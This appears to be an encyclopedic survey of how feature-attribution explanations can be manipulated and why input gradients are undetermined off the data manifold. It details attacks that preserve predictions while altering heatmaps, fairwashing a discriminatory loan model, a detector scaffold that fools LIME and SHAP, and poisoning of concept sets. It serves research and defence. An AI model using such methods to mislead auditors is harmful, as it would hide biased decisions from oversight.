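# Robustness of feature-level and input-level attributions under adversarial manipulation

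## What attributions explain and what an attacker can change

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides the credit for one of a machine-learning model's predictions among the parts of its input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. For a language model they are tokens, and for a credit model they are the columns of a table. Doctors, auditors and engineers use attributions to check which parts of the input a prediction depended on, because deep neural networks have far too many parameters to read directly. The law is another reason to use them. In the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) interpret the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving citizens a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them.

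Attributions are easy to falsify. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to images that a person could not see. The network predicted the same label, but the heatmap highlighted a different part of the image. They were concerned about pathology slides, because if a doctor uses the highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy, an attacker who can move that region can change the biopsy site. Later researchers manipulated attributions by changing the network's weights or the data used to produce the explanation.

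Researchers still dispute why this happens. Some hope that explanations based on features inside the network will be more stable than those based on raw pixels. Testing this requires precise terms, because "feature-level attribution", the general name for attributions that involve something inside the network, covers at least three different things.

### One network, cut in two

Cut a network at one of its hidden layers and write it as

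$$f(x) = h(\varphi(x)).$$

The lower part, $\varphi$, takes the input $x$ and returns a vector $z = \varphi(x)$ of hidden activations, one number per unit. The upper part, $h$, turns those activations into the output, usually the score of a single class before the final step converts scores into probabilities. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call this split of the network a slice, and much of the literature uses it under various names. The notation also varies, and in their paper $h$ is the lower part.

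The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, which measures how fast the output changes as each input component changes by a tiny amount. The chain rule splits it at the cut:

$$\nabla f(x) = J_\varphi(x)^\top\, \nabla h(\varphi(x)), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

$J_\varphi$ is the Jacobian of the lower part, a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input component. Each entry is the rate at which a hidden unit changes with an input component. The entries of $\nabla h$ are the rates at which the output changes with each hidden unit.

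Suppose a network has two input pixels and two hidden units. Pixel 1 changes the units at rates 3 and −1, pixel 2 changes them at rates 1 and 2, and the output responds to the units at rates 0.5 and 2. Pixel 1 scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5, and pixel 2 scores 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5. If an attacker raises the first rate from 3 to 5, pixel 1's score changes from −0.5 to +0.5, while the hidden units' scores stay at 0.5 and 2.

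This simple example shows the appeal of working at the hidden layer, but it is contrived. In a real network, changing $x$ also changes $\varphi(x)$, so the gradient of $h$ is evaluated at a new point and need not resemble the old one.

### Four things that go by the name of explanation

The two factors make it possible to separate four objects that papers often run together.

| Kind | What receives a score | What the scores explain | Simplest gradient form |
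|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level attribution | each input component | the output | $J_\varphi(x)^\top \nabla h(\varphi(x))$ |
| Hidden-representation heatmap | each input component | the activations of a hidden layer | $J_\varphi(x)^\top u$, where $u$ weights the units |
| Attribution to hidden units | each unit or channel | the output | $\nabla h(\varphi(x))$ |
| Concept attribution | a labelled direction $v$ in activation space | the output | $\nabla h(\varphi(x)) \cdot v$ |

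A hidden-representation heatmap looks exactly like an ordinary heatmap, so the two are easy to confuse. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, draw one for each layer with trainable weights in small image classifiers. Each map is the size of the image and marks the pixels that determine that layer's representation. The part of the network above that layer does not affect the map. Evidence that such maps are stable under attack is therefore evidence about $\varphi$, and does not show whether the network's reliance on particular hidden units is also stable.

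Attribution to hidden units runs the other way, from the output down to the cut. Leino and colleagues define the influence of unit $j$ as the average of $\partial h/\partial z_j$ over a chosen set of inputs, such as all images of one class. They matched the original network at recognising a class while keeping only the most influential units of one layer, as few as 1%. Activation is a poor substitute for influence. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, switched off filters in an image classifier one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with several importance measures. The correlation between activation and the drop was 0.07.

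Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a measure of their own, conductance, which correlated at 0.79. It multiplies the two factors of the chain rule for a single unit and adds up the product along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The choice of formula can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a hidden unit computes $-x$, the output copies the unit, and the input moves from 0 to 1. The output falls to −1. Conductance assigns the unit −1, whereas averaging $\partial f/\partial z_j$ along the same line assigns it +1. Gradient times activation still scored 0.92 in the switching-off test, above conductance, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one at a time is almost a gradient calculation, so the test favors that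 measure. Conductance also depends on $J_\varphi$, so instability in the lower part of the network affects it too.

Concept attribution asks about a direction that a person has named. The best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects pictures of a concept, stripes for instance, together with unrelated pictures, and runs both sets through $\varphi$. A linear classifier then separates the two clouds of activations, and the vector at right angles to the boundary, $v_C$, serves as the direction of "more striped". The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept at input $x$ is

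$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(\varphi(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which this number is positive. Some researchers average the numbers instead. Directions can also come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People label the features afterwards.

Some methods give both feature-level and input-level attributions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, first score the hidden channels and then trace one channel's share of the prediction back to the pixels. For a picture labelled "dog", they can show that a channel for fur mattered more than one for eyes, and where the fur was in the picture. An attacker could target the ranking of the channels or the map for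 one channel, and a robustness figure for the ranking would not apply to the map.

### The standard methods

Several other formulas recur alongside the gradient. Input times gradient multiplies each gradient component by the value of the input there:

$$A_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Input times gradient estimates how much each component contributes to the output relative to an input of zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear model without a constant term, but deep networks are not linear, and their outputs tend to flatten. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so input times gradient gives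 the input an attribution of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output by 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole line from a baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients measures each component's share of the difference between the output at the input, $f(x)$, and the output at the baseline, $f(x')$. In the example, the slope is 1 over half the line and 0 over the rest, so the input receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The shares always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They depend on the baseline, which is often a black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every attribution method contains a similar choice and that researchers should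 report it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works without an explicit baseline. It starts from the output score and hands it down the network layer by layer. Under the epsilon rule, unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ receives from the units $k$ above it

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight between the two and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The result measures how much of the output score reaches each component when every unit pays its suppliers in proportion to what they delivered. A little of the score leaks away into $\epsilon$. LRP also shows how close together the kinds of attribution lie in practice. Run the pass from the output to the pixels and it yields an input-level attribution. Stop it at the cut and it yields scores for hidden units. Start it at the cut and run it down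 to the pixels, and the product is a hidden-representation heatmap.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), applies to convolutional networks, whose hidden layers hold stacks of small spatial maps, one per channel. Write $A^k$ for the map of channel $k$, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ and $Z$ for the number of positions in a map. Then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

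Grad-CAM measures where in the image the channels that raise the class score are active. For the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to cover the image. The method is closer to an attribution to hidden units than to the input, because it uses the gradient of $h$ and the activations from $\varphi$ but not the Jacobian of $\varphi$. Users nevertheless read the map as a heatmap of the input, and surveys classify the method as input attribution.

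### Three ways to attack

In an input attack, the adversary makes a small change $\delta$ to the input so that the explanation changes and the prediction does not. Ghorbani and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x).$$

$A$ is the attribution, and $D$ measures how far two attributions differ. The first condition caps the change to any single pixel. To solve the problem, they differentiate $D$ with respect to the pixels, take a small step that increases $D$, clip the image back within the cap and repeat, 300 times in their experiments. They then keep the image whose attribution changed most, among those that kept their label. Because the attribution is already a derivative, and its own derivative is zero in a ReLU network, they replace ReLU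 with a smooth approximation while building the attack. The finished image also alters the original network's attribution.

The attacker could be anyone who supplies the input, such as a loan applicant, or who can alter it before it reaches the network, such as someone with access to a hospital's image server. The attacker also needs the network's weights or a good copy of them, but doesn't change the weights.

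Papers differ in how closely an attack must preserve the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues require only the same label, which would allow the network's confidence to fall from 95% to 55%. A heatmap that shifts with such a drop may partly reflect a real change in the network's output. One of the attacks Carbone and colleagues test penalizes any change in the output. A recent attack, *eXIAA* (2025), likewise aims to avoid significantly changing the classification.

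An ordinary adversarial example changes the label, so the explanation should change too, as Nielsen and colleagues insist. The appendix to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* tests images altered until the network labelled them zebras, but this provides little evidence about attacks on explanations. Many of Carbone and colleagues' results also concern perturbations aimed at the classification, including some that failed to flip the label. Their other results concern perturbations aimed at the heatmap, which are a harder test.

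Model manipulation leaves the input alone and changes the weights. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that decides loans largely by the applicant's gender and wants its explanations to point to income. The bank trains a second network $\tilde f$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \|f(x_i) - \tilde f(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|A_{\tilde f}(x_i) - A^{*}\|^2,$$

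where the first sum keeps the outputs on the data and the second pulls the explanations towards a target $A^{*}$ of the bank's choosing. Whoever trains, fine-tunes or ships the model can do this, and often that is the very party whose conduct the explanation should expose.

An attack succeeds only if the model's outputs on real data, including held-out data, stay nearly the same. Heo and colleagues accepted a slight loss of accuracy. Anders and colleagues later tried the harder task of preserving the class probabilities at every data point. Randomising the weights also changes a heatmap, but it wrecks the outputs, so researchers use it to check explanation methods and do not count it as an attack.

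An adversary can change the manipulated network's outputs freely away from the data, which allows many different changes if real inputs lie near a thin surface in input space, the data manifold. Attacks on the gradient and Integrated Gradients need this freedom because both methods depend only on the function the network computes, so identical functions get identical scores. LRP lacks that guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with equal outputs on every possible input can receive different LRP scores, so an auditor who compared only outputs, however thoroughly, could miss the difference.

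Tampering with the examples that define a concept has no counterpart for plain heatmaps, since no example pictures go into them. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, study an adversary who can read and write the concept pictures, before or after somebody collects them, and who has the model or a stand-in for it. The adversary changes each picture by at most a small amount per pixel, so as to bring its hidden activations as close as possible to a chosen point $\mu$:

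$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\varphi(x + \delta) - \mu\|.$$

If $\mu$ is the average activation of unrelated pictures, the concept loses its meaning. If $\mu$ is the average for another concept, the first concept takes on the second one's importance, which can make corgis appear important for classifying honeycombs. The altered concept pictures must still look right to a person. The attacker leaves the model, the unrelated pictures and the images being explained unchanged, so every prediction stays the same.

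An attacker who alters a concept set corrupts every explanation later built on it, whereas altering an input corrupts only one. An attacker could also influence TCAV scores by choosing the unrelated pictures, perhaps without altering any pixels. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that the scores may depend strongly on this "rather arbitrary" choice.

### Measuring how far an explanation moved

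Most experiments report top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring components that two attributions have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(a,b) = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(a) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Suppose an image has ten pixels and an input attack changes their scores as follows.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 22 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
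| After | 12 | 25 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The top three pixels are 1, 2 and 3 before the attack and 2, 5 and 6 after it. The two sets share only pixel 2, so the top-3 overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. With $k = 5$, the sets are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 5, 6, 7}, which share pixels 1, 2 and 5, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

The attack was equally strong in both calculations, but a larger $k$ raises the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated rankings of $d$ components share a fraction $k/d$ of their top $k$ on average, which here means 0.3 for the top three and 0.5 for the top five. Published figures also need correcting for chance. Carbone and colleagues show a handwritten digit for which an ordinary network's heatmap keeps an overlap of 0.46 after a failed attack, but they count the top 30% of pixels, so chance alone would give 0.30. For one of their attacks they count the top 60%.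 They also rank pixels by absolute score, so strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes the top half of the words in a sentence.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ordering. With $r_i$ the difference between component $i$'s rank before and after, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

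Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and averages 0 for unrelated orders. In the ten-pixel example, the squared differences sum to 90 and $\rho$ is 0.45. The measure weights the unimportant bottom of the ranking as heavily as the top, and shared zeros inflate it. Two random maps that are zero on the same half of the pixels correlate above 0.8, according to *A Note about* (2018).

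Structural similarity comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over two maps $a$ and $b$ and compares their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. Because SSIM compares neighbourhoods, it is sensitive to whether a bright patch kept its shape, unlike the other two measures. For the same reason, it suits pixel heatmaps and Grad-CAM grids but makes no sense for a list of channels, whose order is arbitrary. A comparison between pixels and hidden units has to use rank correlation or top-k overlap, with $k$ set to the same percentage for both.

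## The view that data leave input gradients undetermined off the manifold

Training fits a network's outputs to a set of examples, and testing checks them on further examples of the same kind. A gradient, however, measures how the output would change if one pixel changed and its neighbours did not, and such a change seldom produces a realistic image. Anders and colleagues argue that attributions can be manipulated because the data determine the network's outputs only on the thin surface that realistic inputs occupy, while most of the gradient points away from that surface.

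### The data manifold

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost all points in that space are images that look like static. Only a few kinds of small change turn a picture of a 3 into another plausible 3, such as slanting it, thickening the stroke or widening a loop. The data manifold is the surface that such changes trace out. Its dimension $d$ is the number of independent changes available at each point. According to the manifold hypothesis, $d$ is much smaller than $D$, the number of input components.

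Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring images, using the fact that the number of images within a radius $r$ on a $d$-dimensional surface grows like $r^d$. They obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 ($D$ = 3,072) and 26 to 43 for the larger photographs of ImageNet ($D$ = 150,528). As a check, they ran the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free settings and got about ten. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), using a diffusion model, reports 97 for MNIST. That is still only an eighth of the 784 pixels, but the difference between the estimates shows that $d$ is known only loosely. Pope and colleagues also grant that real images may not lie on a manifold at all.

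At a point $x$ on the manifold, the directions that run along the surface form the tangent space, which has $d$ dimensions. The other $D - d$ directions are at right angles to it. If $P$ is the projection onto the tangent space, every gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla f(x) = P\,\nabla f(x) + (I - P)\,\nabla f(x).$$

The tangent component of the input gradient measures how the output changes as one realistic image turns into another, and the off-manifold component measures how it would change as the image stopped being realistic. The outputs at every point on the manifold completely determine the tangent component but do not constrain the off-manifold component.

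Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the sizes of the two parts. To get a manifold they knew exactly, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and generated new digits from it. These digits lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. The tangent component of a random vector there has about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$ of the vector's length. For the gradient of an ordinary classifier trained on the digits, the average was 0.31, so the gradient is related to the data. But the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the tangent component supplies only about a tenth of that total (0.31² ≈ 0.10), and the other nine tenths lie off the manifold.

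### A second classifier with the same outputs

How much could an adversary do with the off-manifold component? Anders and colleagues answer with an extension theorem. Let $S$ be the data manifold and $f$ a smooth function on it. Near any point of $S$, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the rest leave it. For each off-manifold direction $i$, pick any slope $v_i(x)$ that varies smoothly over $S$. Then there is a smooth function $\tilde f$ on the whole input space that equals $f$ everywhere on $S$ and has the gradient

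$$\nabla \tilde f(x) = \big(\partial_1 f(x), \dots, \partial_d f(x),\; v_{d+1}(x), \dots, v_D(x)\big) \quad \text{for } x \in S.$$

The construction is short. In a small patch around a point of $S$, write $y$ for the coordinates along the surface and $t_i$ for the off-manifold ones. Every $t_i$ is zero on the surface, so one can set

$$\tilde f(y, t) = f(y) + \sum_{i>d} t_i\,v_i(y).$$

The added sum is zero on the surface $S$, but its slope in direction $i$ is $v_i$. For example, if the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, the functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 50x_2$ agree on every data point but have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 50). A curved manifold needs many overlapping patches, each with its own formula, and the proof blends these formulas using smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. The formulas all give the same value on $S$, so blending them does not change that value. The slopes of the weights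 also cancel there, because the weights have a constant sum.

The manipulation result follows almost at once. Suppose the adversary wants the explanation to look like a target map $A^*$. Set each off-manifold slope to the target's value there. The new classifier has the same outputs as the old one on all the data, and so the same training, validation and test error. Only the $d$ tangent components of its gradient can miss the target. Anders and colleagues scale both maps so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is harmless because only relative sizes matter in an explanation. Each squared difference is then at most 1, and

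$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\partial_i f(x) - A^*_i(x)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} 0 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}.$$

For ImageNet, with $d$ = 43, the bound is 0.0003. For MNIST, it is 0.017 if $d$ = 13 and 0.12 if $d$ = 97. A bound of 0.12 is weak, because a blank map is already within 0.25 of every target on this scale.

The bound also does not guarantee that the explanation will resemble the target. Its components are directions along and away from the manifold, not pixels. An adversary cannot change the tangent component, so it cannot produce a target that differs from the original gradient only along the manifold. The inequality still holds in that case, because a map with only $d$ nonzero components is close to zero when averaged over all $D$, yet the explanation may look nothing like the target. "Any target" is therefore a fair description when the target is a picture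 that has little to do with the data, since most of such a picture lies off the manifold, but it overstates what an adversary can do with other targets.

Anders and colleagues assume that the data, including all test data, lie exactly on a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the input space, and that the classifier's gradients are bounded. They prove that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it or that training would find it. Their proof covers the gradient, input times gradient, and LRP with the epsilon rule in ReLU networks, where LRP reduces to input times gradient. For input times gradient and LRP, a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its gradient, so the adversary must either choose a target that is zero there or shift the data.

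### The loan example in numbers

The bank that hides its discrimination uses logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability of approval. Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, income runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The gradient of the sum is the list of weights, so gender makes up 90% of the explanation.

The bank then adds a third column for tax paid, which in this example is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax = 0, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the scoring formula without changing any real applicant's score. Adding 1,000 times the expression changes the weights on gender, income and tax from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

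| Applicant | Gender | Income | Tax | Original score | Manipulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 + 0.05 + 0 = −0.85 | −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85 |
| Man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.95 | 0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = 0.95 |

The woman still has a 30% chance of approval, while the man, who has the same income, has a 72% chance. But gender's share of the total weight has fallen from 90% to 0.06%, so the explanation now appears to be about money.

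All possible applicants lie on a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and the direction (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to it. Subtracting the part of the weights in this direction leaves both models with the same tangent component, about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), in which gender again has by far the largest weight. Anders and colleagues therefore propose projecting explanations onto the tangent space. Only one of the three directions lies off the manifold, so the bound $d/D$ would be 2/3, which is too weak to be useful. The manipulation still works because the bank can make the component in that direction arbitrarily large.

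The manipulation works only while the data fit the rule exactly. If a clerk records the woman's tax as 0.199 instead of 0.2, her manipulated score rises by 1 to 0.15, her chance of approval becomes 54%, and the bank approves a loan it would have refused. Real taxes are not a flat share of income, so a bank that tried this on real customers would have to use a much smaller multiple.

### Manipulated image classifiers

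Nobody can write down the second classifier for a deep network and a curved manifold, so Anders and colleagues searched for it by training. They started from the original network and minimised the two-part loss already given for the bank. They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and the larger VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. The target was always a drawing of the number 42.

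It worked on test images that had played no part in the training. The structural similarity between the new explanations and the drawing was about 0.8. Anders and colleagues put the mean squared change in the output probabilities at about 0.001 and the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent. Their detailed figures, which cover the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, vary more than that:

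| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Mean squared change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

On CIFAR-10, the manipulation lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the finished network would probably not notice the drop, but the theorem predicts none. The drop may have occurred because photographs do not lie exactly on a smooth surface or because training stopped short of the best solution, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

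A single manipulated network displayed the 42 under the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, so switching between these methods would not have exposed the manipulation. Manipulation also worked on LRP, although Anders and colleagues ran it with different rules from those in their proof. After they projected the explanations onto an estimate of the tangent space, those of the original and manipulated networks looked alike again, which is some direct evidence that the changes were off the manifold.

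### Methods that query altered inputs

Gradients are slopes at the data points. Other explanation methods instead run the model on altered copies of the input. When those copies lie far from the manifold, the data don't determine the model's outputs on them either. This gives an adversary a cruder form of the same freedom, because changing those outputs can alter the explanation without any control over the slope at the manifold.

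The two best-known methods of this kind are LIME and KernelSHAP. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving nearby copies more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but it alters the input by replacing some columns with typical values from the rest of the data. It takes its weights from game theory so that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

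The copies are often unrealistic. In the loan example, LIME would add separate random noise to income and tax, and practically none of its imaginary applicants would pay 40%. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this into an attack. Their adversary owns a discriminatory classifier $f$ and a harmless one $\psi$, and trains a detector to tell real records from altered copies. The classifier that the adversary deploys is

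$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for real,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Real people get the discriminatory decision, while LIME and KernelSHAP mostly describe $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In each test, $f$ used only race or gender, and $\psi$ used one innocuous feature. The detector was a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. They measured how often the attack displaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature in the explanation, and how often the deployed classifier still made the same decision as $f$ on real test records.

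| Dataset | LIME: explanations diverted | LIME: decisions unchanged | SHAP: explanations diverted | SHAP: decisions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack is close to perfect against LIME. For one defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0 and that of the innocent column from 0 to 0.42. The attack is weaker against KernelSHAP than the middle of the table suggests. The deployed classifier can disagree with $f$ on a real record only when the detector mistakes that record for an altered copy, but on the communities data this changed a quarter of the decisions, which is too many to call the model's outputs nearly unchanged. When $\psi$ used two innocent columns instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS explanations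 and 71% of those for communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several columns.

The attack's success depends on the detector's accuracy. With a poor detector, both methods still ranked race as the most important feature. The attack on LIME became effective once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. The attack began to affect KernelSHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely. Sarpong and Commey likewise attribute the attack to the off-manifold queries. Integrated Gradients falls between the two families because much of its line from the baseline to the input may lie off the manifold.

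### What ordinary training leaves behind

Everything above requires an adversary. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that, in one simple setting, ordinary training also fails to give the network a sensible off-manifold gradient when the data leave that gradient undetermined.

Their network has one layer of $m$ hidden units:

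$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x).$$

The data lie in a flat subspace of the $D$-dimensional input space, with $\ell$ directions orthogonal to it. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ from random initial values with the usual variance of $1/D$. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.

For a training example $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a scalar multiple of $x$. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of training examples to $w_i$. These all lie in the data subspace, so the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to that subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training. For example, a corner pixel that is black in every training image always has the value zero, so its weights never receive an update, and its gradient score is left over from initialisation.

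At an input $x_0$ in the subspace, only the $k$ active units, those whose input is not negative, contribute to the gradient. Its off-manifold component is the sum of their leftover random parts, each multiplied by $u_i$. The expected squared length of this sum is $k\ell/(mD)$, and Melamed and colleagues show that the actual squared length is very unlikely to fall below half of that. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$,

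$$\big\|(I-P)\,\nabla N(x_0)\big\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2mD}}.$$

(They write $d$ for the number of input components, here $D$.) The bound grows with the share of active units, $k/m$, and with the share of directions off the manifold, $\ell/D$.

For a rough idea of its size, take MNIST. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, hold 95% of the variance. That leaves $\ell$ = 784 − 153 = 631. If half the units are active, the bound is

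$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{631}{2 \cdot 784}} \approx 0.45,$$

and the chance of a smaller value is below one in $10^{17}$. If pixel values are around 1, an image has length √784 = 28. Moving it 2 units in the off-manifold direction would change the output by about 0.9 for as long as the slope held, although nothing in the data supports any change at all.

The proof also connects this result to that of Anders and colleagues. Two copies of the network can start with the same weights inside the data subspace and different random weights outside it. The outside weights do not affect the output for any training example, so training changes both copies in the same way. They end with identical outputs on the whole subspace but different gradients. Ordinary training with different random seeds can therefore produce the kind of pair that the bank had to construct. Bayesian remedies average over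 many networks because this should shrink the random parts of the gradients.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks whose data lie in a linear subspace and whose first layer alone is trained. MNIST does not fit it exactly, because the remaining 5% of the variance changes the weights a little. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also changes the result, because it multiplies the leftover part by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps shrink it to 8% of its original length. Smaller initial weights help in the same way. Melamed and colleagues tested this in three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a constant made the networks harder to fool with off-manifold changes but had almost no effect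 on their robustness to changes within the data subspace. This suggests that the mechanism extends somewhat beyond the setting of the proof.

The manifold's curvature is the more serious complication. Training still adds multiples of training images to the weights, and *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) makes the same observation about a layer inside a network, whose inputs span the learned part of its weights. But on a curved manifold, one training image, treated as a direction, can point partly outside the tangent space at another. Training then changes the off-manifold component, and only the part outside the span of all the data stays fixed. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

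Bordt and colleagues' observations during training fit this picture. The share of the gradient in the tangent space started at the level of a random vector, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. The later fall suggests that training adds to the off-manifold component. They also constructed a classification problem in which a network with no test errors has a gradient that lies in the tangent space for almost half the inputs and at right angles to it for almost half. This network separates the classes by the widest margin, so the data determine its gradient even where it points off the manifold.

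Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had already proposed that training actively creates steep off-manifold slopes. In their account, the boundary between two classes first moves close to the whole image manifold, then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold make this easier because they allow the dimples to be shallow. They observed this process in small examples with two or three input dimensions.

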